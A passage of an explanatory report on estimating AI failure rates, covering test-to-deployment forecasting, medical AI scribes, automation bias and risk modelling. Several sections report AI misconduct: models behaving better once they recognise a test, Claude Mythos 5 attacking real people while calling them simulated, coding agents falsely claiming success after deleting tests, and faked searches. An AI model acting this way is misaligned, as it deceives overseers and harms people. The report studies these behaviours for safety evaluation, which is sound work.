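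where $m$ is the number of versions per consultation and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on versions of the same consultation. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 notes are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. A clean test contains no failures from which to estimate $\rho$, so the analyst has to borrow a value from another test or assume one.

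*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this kind of similarity in a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, because drawing individual questions would have treated the variants as independent.

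The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, the average success rate was 85.8%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, models would have answered all 16 attempts correctly for only 61% of families. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of families. A note-writing assistant with the same pattern might write correct notes for most patients every time but make errors at nearly every visit for a few, perhaps those taking a drug with an unusual name.

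Inconsistency doesn't change $f$, which is an average over all uses, but it affects how much a tester can learn from a test. A prompt that fails one time in six will usually pass if the tester runs it once. All five models solved every family at least once in 16 attempts, so a maker who reran each failure until it passed could report a perfect score. The 2% to 4% error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed.

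### Forecasting failures too rare to see

By running the same prompt many times, evaluators can also forecast failures that a test of ordinary size would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of a model's answers to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers looks safe to anyone who tries it once. But in a large enough deployment, users will send some prompts that produce them much more often.

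The method estimates how high the worst elicitation probability will climb as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

$$\psi(n) = -\log(-\log Q(n))$$

and use a result from the statistics of extreme values. For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $n$:

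$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and converts the extrapolated score back into a probability with $Q = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$. The following made-up example uses only two measured points.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | |
|---|---|---|
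| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | forecast |

The same line gives the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour more often than some threshold, such as half the time. It also gives the chance of at least one bad answer across the whole deployment:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure suits a claim about catastrophe, where one failure may be enough to cause the harm. It can be large even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. For the note-writing assistant, the sum of the $p_i$ is more useful because it is the expected number of bad notes.

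Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close.

The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Because 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably concerned probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

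Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but isn't quite what a developer needs to know. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more complete answers per prompt and searched them for a key ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

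All of this assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix of prompts changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The assumption is easier to defend for the note-writing assistant, since patients don't choose their words to make it fail. The largest deployments Jones and colleagues studied were about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular chatbots answer billions of prompts a day.

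### A small rate and a very large number of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people, as the Australian Psychological Society noted.

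The company also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the test used difficult conversations, the remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that 108,000 people a week received a poor response.

That multiplication is invalid. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce failures, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Also, the 0.15% is a share of people, while the 9% is a share of conversations. If each person had one such conversation a week, a true failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000 failures a week, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200.

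OpenAI measured real use but published only the relative improvement. Readers can still use its figures to compare progress on the tests with progress in practice.

| Topic | Test failures before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50%, 3% | 94% | About 80% |

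The test results closely matched real use for self-harm but overstated the improvement for the other two topics. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the original failures remained on the test, compared with 35% in real use. Nobody outside the company can work out how many people these reductions represent without knowing the failure rates before the update.

The 0.15% is uncertain too, because counting rare events is difficult. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of such messages and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million messages, it would flag 450 of the 500 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the total would be nearly three times the true number. Judging the replies is also difficult. Clinicians who scored model responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of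 the time.

Multiplying the number of users by prevalence and failure rate gives, at best, the number of people exposed to a hazardous situation. A separate estimate has to connect exposure with injury or death. Whether somebody in a crisis comes to harm after a bad reply depends on their state of mind, who else is around and what they do next. Some of the replies counted as failures may have had only minor faults, and some people will come to harm even after an excellent reply.

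### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which evaluators can notice. These clues may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Models can easily recognise most tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of transcripts from several standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

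Recognising a test distorts the failure rate only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added one line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

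An experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave a similar result by a different method. When researchers suppressed features inside the model associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore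 a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

There is no standard correction for turning a test rate into a rate in use, so developers need to measure the gap for each model and each kind of test. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has not done this for Mythos 5.2. The system card links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

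Analysts have good reason not to ignore failures in which the model wrote that it was only in a simulation. During AISI's own testing in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model writes about simulations.

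### Forecasts checked after release

The best way to find out whether a test predicts real use is to write down the prediction and check it later. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with conversations from users who allowed the company to use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts come from real users, their mix roughly matches real use, and they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real ones.

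For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates after release. They also applied the method retrospectively to three earlier models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

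Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as running the simulation, which gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. The simulation had a clearer advantage in the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and was more accurate in 8 of them. The old version's observed rate may therefore be a good enough estimate of $f$ for a routine update, but nobody knows in advance which updates are routine.

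The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, which is 21 times as many. The error came mostly from differences between the simulated software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

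Changes to tools can therefore matter more than changes in what users ask. Experiments by Asgari and colleagues showed that instructions matter too. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, possibly in part because OpenAI updated the standing instructions during that time. A failure rate is specific to the combination of model, instructions and tools for which it was measured.

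The same AI graders also produced both the forecasts and the observed rates, which makes the agreement between them less reassuring. If the graders overlooked half of all failures, both rates would be half the true rate and would still match. The conversations also did not include file attachments, business accounts or software that connects to the model directly. The note-writing assistant would probably fall into the last group.

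Simulations will still usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the bias, much like testing extra interpreted consultations and giving each one less weight.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. The researchers used a second model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools, and a third to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the second model had little information, its simulations fooled the third 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, they fooled the third 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

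Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Despite the data's age, the predictions were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools.

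Developers can also measure the failure rate directly in real use instead of forecasting it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. In about 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success, for example by saying it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Unlike incident records, which list failures without the number of uses, a sample like this gives a rate. However, people have already been exposed to the failures by the time anyone counts them.

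The maker of the note-writing assistant could make its own forecast before launch. With patients' consent, the hospital group could record ordinary consultations and let the new version draft notes that no doctor uses. If the true rate is one invented allergy per 2,000 notes, half the permitted limit, the product has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no errors in 3,000 notes. With about 20,000 notes and up to 12 permitted errors, the chance of demonstrating that the rate is below one in 1,000 rises to nearly 80%, but somebody would have to compare all 20,000 notes with the recordings.

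## Estimating what happens after a failure

To predict how many patients the note-writing assistant will injure, a hospital has to estimate how often the assistant invents something, how often anyone catches the false statement or acts on it, and how often a patient is harmed as a result. The few studies of what happens after the assistant makes a false statement come mostly from medicine, and most of them measure only whether somebody noticed the error.

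### What doctors catch in AI drafts

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) tells clinicians to review everything an AI scribe writes. It also warns that they are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A safety case that relies on a doctor reviewing every note therefore needs evidence that the doctor reads the whole draft, recognises the error and corrects it before anyone else uses the note.

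Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients to test whether doctors would catch them. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. According to Epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, so a survey showing that users are satisfied is poor evidence that they check carefully.

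With only four planted errors, the two-thirds figure may depend as much on those particular errors as on doctors. Notes might also be easier to check than messages, because the doctor has just heard the conversation.

The figure for dictated notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which leaves about one in eight. The figures probably come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied a process that included professional transcriptionists. Finding mistakes is a transcriptionist's job. Misheard words are also easier to notice than an invented allergy, because they often make a sentence absurd, while an invented allergy usually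 reads naturally.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) reports on an AI scribe in ordinary use at the University of California, Davis. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered to use the scribe rated 356 of the notes it drafted for them. They found confabulations in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. These figures include only the errors that the doctors noticed when asked to look for them.

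The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which 14.9% had no edits. Leaving a note unedited wasn't necessarily careless, since the doctors had no concerns about two-thirds of the notes they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and the drafts probably didn't differ that much in quality.

Frequent editing of an AI system's notes doesn't prove that doctors catch its errors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervising a diagnostic system saw a clinically significant reason to edit its notes in 40% of instances. An independent panel then compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care. Many of the edits just shortened the text.

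A better study would compare the recording, the draft and the signed note, and count the errors that clinicians left uncorrected. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* says that little work has compared even drafts with signed notes in real record systems.

Such a study would also need a firm definition of an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI reviewers to check the resulting 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. But when Fox and colleagues told the same reviewing model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A strict reviewer might count only blatant errors, which doctors rarely miss,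 so the measured miss rate could also depend on how strict the reviewer is.

### Doctors who receive faulty advice

Trials of diagnostic advice provide cleaner evidence of automation bias, because the researchers decide when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal advice, and the others a version with deliberate errors in three cases.

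The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with faulty advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the difference on the three with errors was about 28 points. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

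Pathologists in a lung cancer trial resisted the AI's errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that in 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologist adopted the wrong output and became less accurate. The 10% counts only diagnoses that got worse, so it leaves out cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake unaided.

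*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a 7% rate for a similar effect, but the two percentages aren't comparable. Experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right, so the 7% depends on both how often the AI failed and how often experts accepted its failures. A safety case that used 7% as the share of failures people miss would count the AI's failure rate twice. AI advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments, so it did slightly more harm than good on this question. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

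A product's design affects how many errors people accept. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Explanations have been less successful. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

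### Checks that fail together

Makers often add a second check, such as showing the source behind each statement, and multiply the two miss rates to estimate the risk, which can badly understate it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help.

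In 48 cases, though, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| | Doctor kept the right answer | Doctor gave it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation seemed to support the AI | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| No citation seemed to support the AI | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Total | 31 | 17 | 48 |

A safety case might list the citations and the doctor's own judgement as two barriers. The citations failed to expose the wrong answer in 48% of cases, and the doctor deferred to the wrong answer in 35%. If these failures were independent, both would happen in 17% of cases. Both happened in 15 of 48 cases, or 31%.

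The numbers are small, and cause and effect are uncertain because a doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its citations more kindly. The pattern is still worrying for a note-writing assistant that prints the patient's words beside each drug or allergy, because a real quotation could make a false entry look verified, as with the husband's gliclazide.

The general formula shows where the multiplication goes wrong. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the chances that two checks miss a particular error, and assume that for any one error the checks work separately. The share of all errors that gets past both is

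$$E[m_1 m_2] = \bar{m}_1 \bar{m}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

where the bars denote averages over all errors. The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. As a made-up example, suppose half of all errors are blatant and half are plausible, and that every check misses 10% of the blatant ones and 90% of the plausible ones.

| Number of checks | Errors missed if checks were independent | Errors actually missed |
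|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |

Most errors left after the first check are plausible ones, which further checks of the same kind rarely catch. A pharmacist who compares the note with dispensing records would probably help more than another careful reader, because the records contain information that the note doesn't.

Human and AI reviewers may both miss omissions. *For the record* suggests that clinicians find them especially hard to spot, and Fox and colleagues released a companion paper on "omission blindness" in AI judges. If both reviewers mainly check what is written, adding an AI reviewer will do little to catch a missing allergy.

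The traffic-light result calls for similar caution because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the rating models had no particular reason to share them. Those models might share an error that ChatGPT made on its own, and all give it a green light.

The failure rate and the miss rate can also be linked. If the maker halves the number of confabulations but doctors then check less carefully and miss 80% of them instead of 40%, just as many enter patients' records.

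### People using chatbots at home

A person who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has no professional to check the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants named possible conditions and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they normally would at home.

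| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was just as good at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

The transcripts show that some of the models' knowledge was lost during the conversation and some afterward. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Many people who did see a relevant condition didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct, so users had to choose between them without medical training.

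Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures well. A developer who multiplied an exam error rate by the number of users would be using the wrong $f$, because exam questions give a complete description of the patient and real users don't. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, though a higher exam score would not establish that they do. The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill.

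### What people do after a refusal

None of the studies above includes people whom a chatbot refused to help, so they provide no direct measurement of what happens next. The quantity to estimate is a difference:

$$\text{extra harms} = N \times r \times (h_{\text{refused}} - h_{\text{answered}})$$

Here $r$ is the rate of wrongful refusals, and the two $h$ terms are the chances of harm for the same people after a refusal and after an answer. The result is negative if harm would have been more likely after an answer than after a refusal.

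The control group in the study by Bean and colleagues is the nearest substitute, because it shows how people manage without an assigned chatbot. Participants in that group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did. This suggests that a refusal from one of these models would have done the average participant little harm.

That conclusion has limits. With 600 responses in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. People refused by a chatbot may also have lost time or concluded that their question was shameful, neither of which happened to the control group. And an average over ten scenarios doesn't show what would happen in a case like the earlier opioid overdose, where a few minutes could decide whether somebody lives.

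A researcher could measure the missing step fairly cheaply by putting volunteers in a simulated emergency and randomly giving each one an answer, a flat refusal, or a refusal that includes the emergency number. The researcher would then record how long each volunteer took to respond correctly. This would measure people's behavior, but not how many patients die because of the delay.

For the note-writing assistant, the comparison is between the draft it would have written and the note that the doctor types after a refusal.

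### From fewer errors to patient outcomes

Two large studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, traced the effects of AI advice through to patients. With Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician does the work and a language model checks it, which reverses the roles in the note-writing example. The model then raises a green, yellow or red alert.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, wrote the study. The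 doctors also judged care from written records, so care could look better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller records.

A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes more carefully. It randomised 103 clinicians in 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool did write better treatment plans.

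The trial also recorded what clinicians did with the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Much of the benefit of this usually correct check may therefore have been lost because clinicians didn't act on it.

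Combining the two studies gives a very rough estimate of how often errors lead to harm. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented a treatment error in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that it prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to 1 caused. If both results held for the same patients, the tool would prevent about one treatment failure for every 14 treatment errors it prevented, or about 7%, with a range from zero to 18%. "Treatment failure" also includes outcomes much milder than a serious injury, and these were clinicians' errors rather than false statements in notes.

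Rare injuries are harder to study. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, zero in 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate as high as one serious injury per 1,560 patients. The same result in a trial of the note-writing assistant would be compatible with up to about 64 injuries per 100,000 notes, over six times the limit of ten. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the findings need testing in richer countries.

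### The chain for a million notes

We can now complete the chain for the assistant in a health service that produces a million notes a year. The starting rate is one major confabulation per 25 notes, from one of the GPT-4 experiments with a strict template. One error in so few notes is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. But the rate is at least plausible, because doctors in the study by Taylor and colleagues found potentially serious confabulations in 9 of 356 drafts, or about 1 in 40.

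At one in 25, the million notes contain 40,000 major confabulations. Assume that doctors miss between 10% and 50% of them, and that between 0.1% and 5% of the missed ones harm a patient. Both ranges are assumptions, and they give these totals:

| | 0.1% of missed errors cause harm | 5% of missed errors cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors miss 10% | 4 patients | 200 patients |
| Doctors miss 50% | 20 patients | 1,000 patients |

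Measured values can replace the assumed range for missed errors, at least provisionally.

| Source | What people were checking | Share of errors missed or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Lung diagnoses | 10% |
| *For the record* | Notes made by speech recognition | 12% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answers about skin disease | 35% |
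| PcMED Project | Replies to patients' messages | 67% |

These values widen the range. If doctors miss 67% of errors, the worst case rises from 1,000 harmed patients to about 1,300. None of the four shows how often doctors miss confabulations in an AI scribe's notes on an ordinary day. The share of missed errors that cause harm must remain an assumption because the estimate from Penda is wider than the assumed range and concerns a different kind of error.

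The earlier safety case allowed four injuries per 100,000 notes for all confabulations, or 40 per million. A range of 4 to 1,000 per million is too wide to tell whether the assistant meets that limit. More testing of the model would not narrow the range, even if reviewers checked another 100,000 notes and established that the failure rate was exactly one in 25, because the 250-fold spread comes entirely from a fivefold uncertainty about doctors and a fiftyfold uncertainty about consequences.

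A better model would help, unlike better testing of the same model. If major confabulations fell to one in 625 notes, the range would be 0.16 to 40 harmed patients, and the assistant would meet the limit even in the worst case. This assumes that doctors keep checking as carefully as before and that at most 5% of missed errors cause harm.

Measuring how many confabulations doctors miss would take a few weeks. Researchers could plant known errors in drafts during ordinary clinics and, before the notes entered patients' records, remove any the doctors missed. But even an exact measurement would leave the fiftyfold uncertainty about consequences.

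The more valuable study would follow the errors that doctors missed. Reviewers would compare signed notes with recordings, find the confabulations that remain, and check what happened to each patient. If 300 such errors led to no injuries, the share causing harm would probably be below 1%, and the top of the original range would fall from 1,000 to 200. To find 300, reviewers would have to check 15,000 notes if doctors miss half of the major confabulations, or 75,000 if they miss a tenth.

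Following patients forward in time poses an ethical problem, because a reviewer who finds a dangerous error has to correct it. The study would therefore have to use notes at least a year old, from clinics that had kept the recordings with patients' consent. Reviewers would still correct any false entries they found, but the records would already contain a year of consequences.

They should also count how often another clinician acted on a false entry, since this happens more often than injury. In the earlier event tree for invented allergies, one false entry in ten led a prescriber to choose a different drug, and one in fifty led to an injury. At those rates, 300 missed errors would produce about 30 changed prescriptions and six injuries.

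## Estimating harms that have not yet happened

A hospital could count the injuries that followed 300 false statements in its notes. Nobody can do the same for an AI-assisted epidemic or a nationwide blackout, because neither has happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid, in which a catastrophic attack means a blackout for around 100 million people lasting roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which co-wrote the cyber template described earlier.)

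Analysts who want a number anyway estimate each link in the pathway and multiply, much as the hospital did. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the extra harm from AI misuse is

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left(N_j P_j h_j - N_j^0 P_j^0 h_j^0\right)$$

For each attack pathway $j$, $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the harm from each success. The terms marked with a zero are the same quantities without AI, and the formula subtracts them because criminals would make many of these attempts anyway. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download. A single multiplier is crude because downloading the model helps attackers most when they would otherwise have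 to get past safeguards.

### From benchmark scores to annual damage

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating these quantities from tests of AI models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives hundreds of possibilities (560 in their example), so the analysts keep a few that are realistic, common in past data or likely to change with AI.
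2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The chance of success splits further into stages that must all succeed.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, from incident records and case studies, and have a specialist review the figures.
4. Choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark whose tasks analysts can rank by difficulty.
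5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Join the factors in a Bayesian network and sample from it to get a distribution of expected annual harm.

Murray and colleagues tested the review in the third step by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch a bad baseline figure, though the test involved only one reviewer.

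The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. For each of about five benchmark tasks, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again. The analysts combine the second set of answers mathematically, without asking for a consensus. Few people understand both AI and the field in question, and a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

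Narrow questions are easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can make the total less accurate. Someone judging a whole stage of an attack can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually turn out. Splitting the stage into smaller parts leaves out some routes to success, and the experts may each picture a different route.

### A network with three nodes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with an arrow from each node to the ones it influences. Each node has a probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

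Suppose the first node is whether an AI can solve the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark. The second is whether an attacker who uses the AI breaks into a company's systems, and the third is whether an attacker who gets in then does damage. The first node influences both of the others. The figures are made up.

| | AI can't solve the hardest tasks | AI can solve them |
|---|---|---|
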